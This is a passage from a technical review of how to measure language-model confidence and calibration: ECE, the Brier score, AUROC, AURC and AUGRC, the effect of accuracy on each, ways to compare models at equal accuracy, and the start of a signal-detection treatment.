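How much overconfidence increases as the task gets harder also varies a great deal between models. Michael and colleagues measured this as a slope, which is 0 if confidence follows difficulty fully and 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty. The slope was 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3. It averaged 0.17 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. Accuracy does not explain these differences, because ten of the eleven models scored between 53.0% and 54.5% on LifeEval, where the best possible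 guesses average 56.8%. Their ECE still ranged from 0.025 to 0.267. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 8-billion one (53.5% against 48.4%) but had the worse ECE (0.185 against 0.142), because its average confidence was 12 points higher.

The researchers registered their plan in advance but later changed how they scored LifeEval, and one narrow task may not represent others. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reported similar results for twelve models. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.20 on a standard set of tasks and 0.42 on a hard set. On the standard set, it was 0.408 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.168 for its 30-billion-parameter counterpart.

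ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so a scaling study should also plot average confidence and accuracy as separate curves. If confidence stays flat while accuracy rises toward it, the rise in accuracy explains the fall in ECE.

### Studies that found little connection

Kadavath and colleagues found no correlation between ECE and accuracy across BIG-Bench tasks, which fits with the hard-easy effect if their models' confidence followed difficulty closely. With lettered options, their largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for it. The models in LifeEval had to state their confidence as a number, and the non-reasoning ones rounded it to a multiple of 5% about nine times in ten.

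*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. It measured calibration with the Brier score and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is like ECE but squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. On the exam set MMLU, the correlation between RMS calibration error and accuracy was 0.20 across chat models and 0.025 across base models, which have had no chat training. Across image classifiers, it was 0.15. The paper concluded that RMS calibration error measures something distinct from capability and recommended it over the Brier score.

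Accuracy can affect ECE and AUROC within a scaling curve even when its correlation with them is low across a mixed collection of models, because opposite trends in different families can cancel out. This happened with both metrics in the study by Galil and colleagues. In the DLA family of image classifiers, ECE got worse with size while AUROC improved, and the reverse happened in the XCiT family.

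The other reason is that ECE can fall and then rise as accuracy increases, and a correlation coefficient can miss such a relationship. If a group of models all reported 90% confidence and their accuracies were spread evenly from 80% to 100%, accuracy would determine ECE completely, but the correlation between them would be zero.

The direction of the trend can also depend on the test images. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. On ordinary test images, larger models in most families were more accurate but had slightly higher ECE. On images unlike the training data, such as blurred or pixelated ones, calibration improved with size. This pattern is consistent with the hard-easy effect, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

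The trends on ordinary images became clear only after temperature scaling, which uses a single factor, fitted on separate data, to make all of a model's confidences more or less extreme without changing its answers. Minderer and colleagues call average over- or underconfidence a confounder that can hide differences in calibration, and report ECE before and after removing it.

### Calibration error in small samples

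ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the observed accuracy in each bin differs from the true accuracy by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time, and consistently measured a large calibration error. The bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models. ECE can also underestimate calibration error, because overconfidence in one half of a wide bin can cancel out underconfidence in the other.

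The chance error depends on accuracy. In a bin of *m* answers with true accuracy *p*, the observed accuracy is off by about 0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*) on average, which is largest at 50% accuracy. The table gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences all lie very close to its accuracy, measured with ten bins of equal size:

| True accuracy | 200 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
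|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.088 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 80% | 0.070 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 95% | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.005 |

On 1,000 questions, the measured calibration error of a family of perfectly calibrated models would fall by more than half as accuracy rose from 50% to 95%. Using more bins makes this spurious drop larger, because each bin holds fewer answers.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers give less bias than bins of equal width. They recommend either subtracting an estimate of the chance error from each bin or using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting the relationship between confidence and accuracy on one part of the data and measuring the error on another, so that a poor fit can only lower the estimate.

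We can also find a particular study's chance error by simulation. We mark each answer correct with a probability equal to the model's confidence, compute ECE on these simulated grades, and repeat this a few hundred times. The average is the ECE we would expect from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. If the large models' measured ECE is close to that average, we cannot tell from the study how well calibrated they are.

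### The parts of the Brier score

The Brier score has no bins, but accuracy affects it more than it affects ECE. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts. Write *q* for the share of correct answers among all answers with the same confidence *c*. Then:

Brier score = average of (*q* − *c*)² + average of *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the calibration error, squared. The second part, called refinement, is small when the confidence sorts answers into groups that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. The average of *q* over all answers is the accuracy *a*, and the average of *q*² is *a*² plus the variance of *q*. The second part therefore equals *a*(1 − *a*) minus that variance, which gives:

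Brier score = calibration error + *a*(1 − *a*) − resolution

Resolution is the variance of *q*, which measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence. The middle term depends only on accuracy. It is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%.

The three perfectly calibrated models from the section on AUROC show how much this matters:

| Model | Accuracy | *a*(1 − *a*) | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
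|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11% | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.097 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| Large | 82% | 0.148 | 0.026 | 0.122 | 0.72 |

The small and medium models have nearly the same Brier score, although the small model's confidence is almost useless and the medium model's is very good. The large model answers the most questions correctly but has the worst Brier score.

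The same term, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), explains why Kadavath and colleagues saw no improvement in Brier scores with size on programming problems, where small models were almost always wrong. A model that solves 2% of the problems and always reports 2% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.02. A model that solves half of them would need a resolution of 0.23 to match that score, close to the maximum of 0.25 at that accuracy. Brier scores can therefore stay flat with size even if larger models are much better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

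The calibration term can also dominate the Brier score. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia to predict P(IK). Its AUROC was much higher on arithmetic than on Python functions, but its Brier score was worse (0.194 against 0.164). On Lambada, the missing-word task, its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give, because its confidence was low on nearly every question. When the researchers added these tasks to the training, the Brier score fell to 0.042 on arithmetic and 0.108 on Lambada.

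Some studies use a different version of the Brier score, which covers the probabilities of all the answer options and not just the chosen one. A model can do well on it only by giving the right option a high probability, so a model that is nearly always wrong cannot get a good score by reporting low confidence. This version is tied even more closely to accuracy, and Ren and colleagues found correlations of 0.955 for chat models, 0.986 for base models and 0.985 for image classifiers. They consider the Brier score useful for comparing calibration methods on one model but "highly misleading" for comparing models.

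The two versions also give different values for the two stock predictors in the first section. The version that uses only the chosen answer gives 0.0475 and 0.16, while Galil and colleagues, who used all three options, report 0.096 and 0.54.

An accurate model can still have a poor Brier score when it states its confidence in words or numbers. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 leading models this way, and the most accurate model did not have the best Brier score. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than the benchmark's random but calibrated baseline.

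### AURC and attempts to remove accuracy from it

If confidence is unrelated to correctness, withholding the least confident answers leaves a random sample of all answers. At any coverage, the expected error rate in that sample is the model's ordinary error rate, 1 − *a*. AURC averages this error rate, the selective risk, over all coverages, so its expected value is also 1 − *a*.

With perfect confidence, every correct answer comes before every wrong one. Selective risk is then zero until coverage reaches *a*, and (*c* − *a*)/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. The area under this curve is

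lowest possible AURC = 1 − *a* + *a* ln *a*

A model with 50% accuracy that gives every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong one has an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of about 0.153. A model with 90% accuracy and uninformative confidence has an AURC of about 0.10. Lower AURC is better, so the metric ranks the second model above the first.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem et al., 2025) shows that AURC is an error rate in which confident errors count more. Each error has a weight of −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of answers with lower confidence. An error at median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and an error with higher confidence than 99% of answers has a weight of 4.6. The weights average 1 over all answers, so AURC equals the error rate when confidence is uninformative.

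Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the lowest AURC possible for a model's accuracy. Galil and colleagues tested it on two imaginary models that give every answer the same confidence, one with 20% accuracy and one with 80%. The confidence is equally useless in both, so a measure of confidence alone should be the same for both. But excess AURC was 0.318 for the less accurate model (0.8 − 0.482) and 0.178 for the more accurate one (0.2 − 0.022).

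Subtracting the lowest possible AURC from 1 − *a* leaves −*a* ln *a*, which gives 0.322 and 0.179 for the two models, close to the reported values. This difference rises with accuracy up to 37%, then falls. For a family of models with useless confidence, it would fall from 0.37 at 40% accuracy to 0.09 at 90%, and a scaling study would report that their confidence had become about four times better.

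Normalized AURC divides excess AURC by its value for useless confidence, −*a* ln *a*, where *a* is accuracy. The result is 0 for perfect confidence and 1 for useless confidence at any accuracy, but accuracy still has some effect on the scores in between.

### AUGRC and the case for including accuracy

Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to include accuracy in a way that is easy to follow. It is the share of all questions that a system both answers and gets wrong, averaged over confidence thresholds. We can derive its formula by drawing two questions at random and using the confidence of the first as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the second answer is wrong and passes the threshold. This can happen in two ways:

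- Both answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)². Either is equally likely to have the higher confidence, so this case adds (1 − *a*)²/2.
- The first answer is correct and the second is wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *a*). The wrong answer has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)²/2

The ten answers in the first section have an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.75. The formula gives 0.14 for them, while averaging over the ten rows gave 0.16. The two differ because each wrong answer also passes the threshold set by its own confidence. The difference is (1 − *a*)/(2*n*) for *n* questions, which is negligible in a real study.

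With AUROC at 0.8, AUGRC is 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175 at 50% accuracy and 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023 at 90%. The next table compares AUGRC with the other scores. The table is for a hypothetical model that gives high confidence to 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and low confidence to the rest. These shares are the same in every row, so AUROC stays at 0.8. Answers with equal confidence are ordered randomly.

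| Accuracy | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC | AUGRC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.161 | 0.50 | 0.352 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.292 | 0.139 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.087 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.34 | 0.023 | 81% |

All the scores improve with accuracy, including the two that researchers introduced to correct for it. Normalized AURC changes the least.

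Traub and colleagues argue that a good metric should depend on accuracy. Selective prediction is meant to prevent wrong answers from reaching the user unnoticed. A system can do this by making fewer mistakes or by detecting more of them, and the user benefits equally from both. The two are also hard to separate in practice, because a confidence method can change the classifier itself, for example when the method needs special training. A metric that ignores accuracy could give a better score to a method that ranks answers well but makes the model worse at the task.

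Accuracy usually affects AUGRC more than ranking does. A model with 50% accuracy scores 0.125 even if its confidence scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one. A model with 90% accuracy and random confidence scores 0.05, which is better because lower AUGRC means fewer accepted errors. For a company choosing between the two, AUGRC favors the right model if the company will answer most of the questions. If it will answer only the most confident 40%, the less accurate model would make no mistakes, and AUGRC would favor the wrong model because it averages over all thresholds.

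Traub and colleagues make a different criticism of AURC, that it can get worse when both accuracy and ranking improve. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, they found that one method had higher accuracy and AUROC than another but a worse AURC. A few very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images caused this. AURC is therefore especially sensitive to wrong answer keys on questions that are easy for a model. AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed. On five of six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which confidence methods ranked in the top three.

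Galil and colleagues object to any score that combines accuracy and ranking, because an improvement could come from either. That objection is decisive for a study of self-knowledge. A reader who knows the accuracy *a* can still calculate AUROC from AUGRC, since subtracting (1 − *a*)²/2 from AUGRC and dividing the result by *a*(1 − *a*) gives 1 − AUROC. AUROC cannot be calculated this way from AURC, because AURC also depends on where in the ranking the errors are.

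For systems with a fixed accuracy requirement, Galil and colleagues recommend comparing models by the coverage they can reach at that accuracy. In their study, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better overall accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But it could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. Choosing between the two by AURC would therefore give a user who needs 95% accuracy the wrong classifier.

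They also suggest that this measure evens out differences in accuracy, but it does so only partly. In the table above, coverage jumps from 0% to 81% while AUROC stays the same. The jump is larger when confidence scores are uninformative. Under a 95% accuracy requirement, a model with 94% accuracy then has an expected coverage of 0%, while one with 95% accuracy has a coverage of 100%.

### Choosing a metric

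The table lists what affects each metric apart from how well confidence tracks correctness, and the question the metric can answer.

| Metric | What else affects it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Which questions the model gets wrong | How often does a correct answer have higher confidence than a wrong one? |
| ECE | Accuracy, if confidence does not move with it; the number of questions and bins | Do the stated probabilities match the frequencies on these questions? |
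| Brier score | Accuracy, through *a*(1 − *a*) | How close are the probabilities to the outcomes? |
| AURC | The error rate; a few very confident errors | What is the error rate among answered questions, averaged over all coverages? |
| Excess AURC | Accuracy, through −*a* ln *a* | How far is AURC from the best value possible at this accuracy? |
| Normalized AURC | Accuracy, to a lesser degree; a few very confident errors | Where does AURC lie between perfect and useless confidence? |
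| AUGRC | Accuracy, by a known formula | What share of all questions ends in an undetected error, averaged over thresholds? |
| Selective risk at a fixed coverage | Accuracy | What is the error rate if the system answers this share of questions? |
| Coverage at a required accuracy | Accuracy, with sudden jumps near the requirement | How many questions can the system answer and still meet the requirement? |

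## Comparing models at equal accuracy

Accuracy can affect all the metrics above, so a researcher testing whether larger models judge their own answers better may want to compare equally accurate models. Apart from correcting the metric by formula, there are five main ways to do this. They hold different things fixed and can lead to different conclusions about the same two models. In psychology, *Unskilled, underperforming, or unaware?* (Grabman and Dodson, 2024) tested competing explanations of why more skilled people monitor their own answers better.

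Consider a small and a large model that answer the same 1,000 questions, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Questions | Small model's chance of being right | Large model's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 400 | 50% | 90% |
| C | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| D | 400 | 10% | 10% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, since each one's confidence equals its chance of being right, and neither has any information about its answers beyond how hard the question is for it. In that sense their self-knowledge is equal. But the small model has an accuracy of 34% and an AUROC of 0.80, while the large one has 54% and 0.89, so a scaling study would report that self-knowledge improves with size.

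### Resampling answers at random

The simplest way to match accuracy is to discard answers at random. The small model has 340 correct and 660 wrong answers, so we discard 320 of the wrong ones. The large model has 540 correct and 460 wrong answers, so we discard 80 of the correct ones. Both now have an accuracy of 50%.

| | Small, all answers | Large, all answers | Small, resampled | Large, resampled |
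|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34% | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| AURC | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The difference in AURC shrinks from 0.23 to 0.04, because most of it came from the difference in accuracy. Random resampling leaves AUROC the same on average. About 30% of the small model's errors have a confidence of 50%, compared with 11% of the large model's, both before and after resampling. Resampling therefore equalizes the number of errors but not the mix of errors.

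Resampling by correctness also creates calibration error. Removing half of the small model's wrong answers leaves it right on 66% of the answers to which it gave 50% confidence. Researchers should therefore not report ECE or the Brier score after this kind of resampling.

Resampling is still useful as a control. It didn't close the AUROC gap that Grimbly found between English and African languages, so any change under another matching method had to come from which questions that method kept.

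Matching models at equal accuracy discards data. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, matching it to 50% accuracy leaves 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. Repeatedly drawing different sets of 50 correct answers and averaging the results makes use of all the correct answers, but the average still depends on the same 50 errors.

### What equal accuracy guarantees

A model's ROC curve shows the share of its correct answers and the share of its wrong answers that pass each confidence threshold. Ding and colleagues proved that, when two models are equally accurate, one has an ROC curve at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if its curve of selective risk against coverage is also at least as good everywhere.

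The proof works by counting. Suppose models X and Y each have 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, and each gives only its 50 most confident answers. If 5 of X's 50 are wrong and 10 of Y's are, then X gives 45 correct answers and Y gives 40. X has the lower selective risk, 10% against 20%. Since both models started with the same totals, X also gives a larger share of its correct answers and a smaller share of its wrong ones, so its point on the ROC curve is better. The same argument applies at every coverage, and it also works in reverse, from the ROC curve to selective risk.

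This comparison fails when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose a third model has 90 correct and 10 wrong answers, and 5 of its 50 most confident answers are wrong. Its selective risk is 10%, the same as X's, but those 50 answers include half of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, as expected from a random order.

The theorem doesn't cover curves that cross. Suppose two models each get four of six questions right. The first model's wrong answers are its most and least confident, while the second's rank third and fourth in confidence. AUROC is 0.5 for both, but AURC is 0.44 for the first and 0.26 for the second, because the first model's most confident answer is wrong. Plotting the whole curves is therefore worthwhile even after matching accuracy.

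### Choosing questions by difficulty

Psychologists often match accuracy by adjusting task difficulty for each person. A common procedure makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after every mistake. The difficulty settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%.

A few tasks for language models have a similar difficulty setting, such as the width of the age range in LifeEval (Michael et al.). Ordinary benchmarks have no such setting, so the researcher has to pick harder questions for the stronger model.

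In the example, we can bring both models to 70% accuracy. The small model gets 100 questions from group A and 100 from group B. The large model gets 100 questions from A or B and 100 from group C. Each model now has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 50% chance on the other half. AUROC is 0.74 for both, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

We could also have given the large model 300 questions from groups A and B and 100 from group D. Its accuracy would again be 70%, but its AUROC would be 0.86, because very easy questions are simple to tell apart from nearly impossible ones. So besides matching average accuracy, we have to match the spread of difficulty or keep it narrow for both models.

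#### Separate samples for choosing and scoring

If we choose questions using the same answers we then score, the result is biased. Suppose we ask each model every question four times and keep the questions it gets right exactly three times. We would keep about 131 questions for the small model and 172 for the large one, and both would appear to be 75% accurate. But on new answers to those questions, the small model would score 58% and the large one 84%. Many of the small model's questions come from group B, where it got three right by good luck, while most of the large model's come from groups A and B, where it got only three right by bad luck.

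The AUROC of the original answers would be exactly 0.5 for both models. Each question we kept contributes three correct answers and one wrong answer, all with the same confidence, so after this selection we can't measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

To avoid this, the researcher can use one set of answers to sort questions by difficulty and a fresh set to compute accuracy and AUROC. If the models' accuracies on the fresh set differ, the researcher needs to adjust the mix of questions and compute the final scores on another fresh set of answers.

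Difficulty ratings from other models are an alternative. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measured difficulty as the error rate across a population of models. On two sets of competition math problems, these ratings correlated moderately (0.47 to 0.59) with a single model's uncertainty, measured by how inconsistent its answers were when the problem was altered. The ratings are therefore an imperfect guide to how hard a question is for a particular model.

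Grimbly shows this trade-off. Difficulty ratings from thousands of public leaderboard models had an average correlation of 0.62 with each tested model's own errors. Ratings from the other models in the study had a higher correlation, 0.74, but those models shared many of the tested model's mistakes, so their ratings may over-correct for difficulty.

#### How matching by difficulty can hide a real gap

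Grimbly also matched accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions, or by giving hard questions more weight. The AUROC gap between English and the African languages then fell from 0.216 to near zero, and its sign depended on the method and the difficulty ratings.

But because English confidence ranks answers poorly on the hardest questions, the match compares the models' ordinary performance in African languages with their worst performance in English. When Grimbly instead divided the questions into tenths by their difficulty in English and compared the languages within each tenth, between 0.116 and 0.196 of the gap remained. Accuracy still differed within most of these tenths, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either. Grimbly recommends reporting an adjusted gap next to the raw one, along with the questions and difficulty ratings used to calculate it.

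ECE in the African languages was 0.19 higher than on all English questions but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, many of which the models answered confidently and wrongly. A scaling study that gives larger models harder questions could produce the same reversal and report that the larger models are worse calibrated.

Harder questions can also differ in subject. Questions about global facts made up 20.9% of Grimbly's benchmark but 37.0% of its harder English questions. Wrong answer keys are also more common among harder questions, because a question with a wrong key seems hard when models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. If 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and all 30 are in a hard subset of 200, the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 15%.

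The error estimate needs to include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Grimbly repeatedly resampled the questions and redid the matching each time. In one version of the comparison, removing 27 of 479 questions changed the sign of the matched difference.

### Keeping only questions on which the models agree

If we keep only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, the two models necessarily have the same accuracy. They also make errors on the same questions, which neither of the previous designs achieves. The study of three models on MMLU-Pro that found worse Brier scores at larger sizes used this filter.

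If errors within each group are independent, the two models in our example would agree on about 660 questions, with both right on 270 and both wrong on 390. AUROC on these questions is 0.96 for both models. The filter removes the large model's spurious advantage, but both models now score much higher than they did on the full set. Most of the shared errors come from group D, where both models have low confidence, and nearly all the shared correct answers come from groups A and B.

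The more models a study includes, the more extreme the questions left after filtering become. With twenty models, the filter keeps only questions that are trivial or impossible for all of them. Any confidence score that separates the trivial questions from the impossible ones will have a high AUROC, which may hide a real difference between the models.

#### What happens without the agreed questions

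Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, applied the opposite filter. They first asked 20 leading models to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question, then had the models try it. For each question, they calculated one score for the models' overall performance and another for the models' overall confidence.

On SQuAD, a set of factual questions that normally come with a passage of text, the two scores had a correlation of 0.591. Moran and Whiting then kept only the questions that between 10% and 90% of the models got right and for which between 10% and 90% said yes, and the correlation fell to 0.230. On Omni-MATH, a set of very hard math problems, it fell from 0.431 to 0.075. The correlation hardly changed, from 0.360 to 0.344, when models looked back at math problems they had solved and judged whether they could have done so without extra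 context.

Part of this fall is statistical, because removing extreme questions leaves less variation to explain, which lowers almost any correlation. If the filter halved the spread of the performance scores and the underlying relationship stayed the same, a correlation of 0.591 would fall to about 0.34. The actual drop, to 0.230, is larger, but the filter also narrowed the range of the confidence scores.

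Moran and Whiting's comparison of pairs of models doesn't have this problem. For every pair, they checked whether the more confident model on a question was also more likely to get it right. They found a small association, but it disappeared when they included only pairs with similar accuracy. It remained only on a set of math problems where some models worked out the solution before answering whether they could solve it.

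A model's own judgment often predicted which of its answers were correct less well than the average judgment of all the models did. On SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku's repeated yes-or-no judgments had an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the average across models. For GPT-4o, the gap was much smaller (0.731 compared with 0.751). Much of what looks like self-knowledge can therefore be knowledge of which questions are hard for language models in general.

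Other evidence suggests that stated confidence reflects more than question difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) grouped questions by how many of three other models had solved them, and compared attempts only within each group. Stated confidence still separated correct from incorrect attempts, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. There are only four such groups, so some differences in difficulty remain within each one. But confidence in a particular attempt can also reflect mistakes in that attempt, unlike a yes-or-no judgment made beforehand.

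*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) controlled difficulty more finely, using perceptual tasks that varied stimulus strength by degrees. On a shape task, stimulus strength alone predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.740. Adding the model's confidence raised the AUROC to 0.810.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model can answer. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only model A got right. P(IK) therefore partly reflected each model's own abilities, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

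*Confidence Comes from Experience* calculated AUROC within levels of difficulty, where recognizing generally hard questions no longer helps. In a scaling study, doing the same shows how much of an improvement with model size remains without that help.

### Having every model judge the same answers

In all the designs so far, each model answers the questions itself. A researcher can instead collect a fixed set of answers, give them to models of every size, and ask for the probability that each answer is correct. The accuracy of the answers, the mix of errors and any mistakes in the answer key are then the same for every model.

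Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size use P(True) to judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, but answers from smaller models were easier for judges of all sizes to classify as right or wrong.

In an ordinary scaling study, the larger model therefore faces a harder test, because it has to judge its own answers. The following AUROC values are invented but follow the pattern that Kadavath and colleagues found:

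| Judge | Small model's answers | Large model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Large model | 0.85 | 0.75 |

A study of self-evaluation, in which each model judges its own answers, would compare 0.70 with 0.75 and report an improvement of 0.05. When both models judge the same answers, the large model is better by 0.15 or 0.13. An ordinary scaling curve can therefore understate how much the ability to judge answers improves with model size.

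*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 15 models and 12 benchmarks. Every model judged answers from all 15. For each problem and answering model, the judges saw eight answers, four correct and four wrong where possible, which also kept accuracy close to 50%. As the answering model got stronger, judges caught far fewer of its errors and accepted only slightly more of its correct answers.

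The study also found that models better at solving the problems were generally better judges. The relationship was roughly linear for problems of medium difficulty, but on easy problems judging ability levelled off or was unrelated to solving ability. Matching the accuracy of the judged answers therefore doesn't control for how well the judges can solve the problems themselves. A large model may simply solve the problem and compare its solution with the proposed answer.

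Judging someone else's answer is also different from self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge because they tend to be ones it already finds plausible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) reports a bias that a test with only third-party answers would miss. Researchers can measure both abilities by including each model's own answers among those it judges.

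### Reaching the same accuracy by different routes

The last design keeps the questions the same and changes the models. We can lower the large model's accuracy by using a copy saved partway through training (an earlier checkpoint) or by storing its parameters with fewer bits (quantization). We can also raise the small model's accuracy by supplying a passage that contains the answer. Once both have the same accuracy, we compare their confidence.

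These changes can themselves affect confidence. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this by comparing smaller models, quantized models, models with shortened reasoning, models with partly degraded memory and models that answered from supplied evidence.

Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration and overconfidence, depending on how they had reached that accuracy. Partial or outdated memory made models much more overconfident than complete ignorance or supplied evidence did. In some narrow ranges, models had lost much of their ability but remained highly confident. If two models differ both in size and in how they reached their accuracy, a difference in their confidence may come entirely from how they reached it.

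Quantization can raise ECE by lowering a model's accuracy while leaving its confidence about the same. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), this raised the ECE of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 0.182 at 16 bits to 0.332 at 4 bits. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ECE rose only from 0.240 to 0.284. The effect also depended on the prompting method. With each model's probabilities averaged over four orders of the answer options, the smaller model's ECE was 0.032 at 16 bits and 0.087 at 4 bits.

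Quantization can also damage ranking. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that quantization reduces the difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. According to *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), earlier research found the largest effects on questions where the original model was already uncertain. A quantized large model is therefore a poor substitute for a large model that is less accurate for other reasons.

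Supplying evidence also changes confidence, but in a more useful direction. Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and its P(IK) was 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, P(IK) rose to 78%. A small model given such articles might match the accuracy of a large model that relies on memory, but comparing them would measure the effect of having the articles as much as the effect of size.

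An earlier checkpoint of the large model has seen fewer training tokens than the finished version, so using one to match accuracy can introduce a difference in training. No way of matching accuracy is neutral, so it makes sense to use several. If the large model gives better confidence estimates than the small one under every matching method, size is a more plausible explanation. If the result changes with the method, it can't support a general claim about size.

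### When not to match

Someone choosing a model to deploy should compare the models without equalizing their accuracy. Suppose a company can accept errors in at most 10% of the answers a model gives. In the example with four groups, the small model can answer only group A (10% of the questions), while the large model can answer groups A and B (50%). The models have equal self-knowledge, but the large one can handle five times as many questions, and a comparison at equal accuracy would hide this.

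In the image classifiers that Ding and colleagues tested, AUPR fell as network size increased, but AURC improved because the larger networks misclassified fewer images.

Grimbly measured how both factors limit the share of questions that models can answer. The models could withhold their least confident answers, but had to keep their error rate in African languages at or below their error rate in English. Under this condition, they could answer only 7.6% of the questions. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, they could have answered 50.8%. Better confidence scores could therefore close about half of the gap to answering every question, and the rest would require more correct answers.

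## Measures that adjust for accuracy

Matching discards answers or changes which questions a study uses. A study can instead keep every answer and correct the measure for accuracy. Psychologists do this with signal detection theory, a model of how people or machines choose between two options when the evidence is noisy.

### Signal detection theory

Suppose a language model has to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. Signal detection theory assumes that each review gives the model one number as evidence. That number averages +*d*′/2 for positive reviews and −*d*′/2 for negative ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The model answers "positive" whenever the number is above zero. The distance between the two averages, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the model can tell the two kinds of review apart.

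We can estimate *d*′ from the answers alone:

*d*′ = z(share of positive reviews called positive) − z(share of negative reviews called positive)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that calls 84% of the positive reviews and 16% of the negative ones positive has a *d*′ of about 2. If the model isn't biased toward either answer, its accuracy is Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point.

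An ideal observer takes its confidence from the same evidence as its answer: the further the number is from zero, the higher the confidence. Its AUROC still depends on *d*′. To see why, reverse the sign of the evidence for negative reviews, so that a number above zero always means a correct answer. Now draw two reviews at random. If the observer gets exactly one of them right, the correct answer has the higher confidence when the two numbers add up to more than zero. The sum of any two numbers is above zero with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), but this includes the *a*² of pairs in which both answers are correct. Exactly one answer is correct in 2*a*(1 − *a*) of pairs, so:

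AUROC = (Φ(*d*′/√2) − *a*²) / (2*a*(1 − *a*))

| *d*′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, gives an intuitive explanation for the rise. On a hard task, more answers are guesses, and even an ideal observer can't tell which guesses are right.

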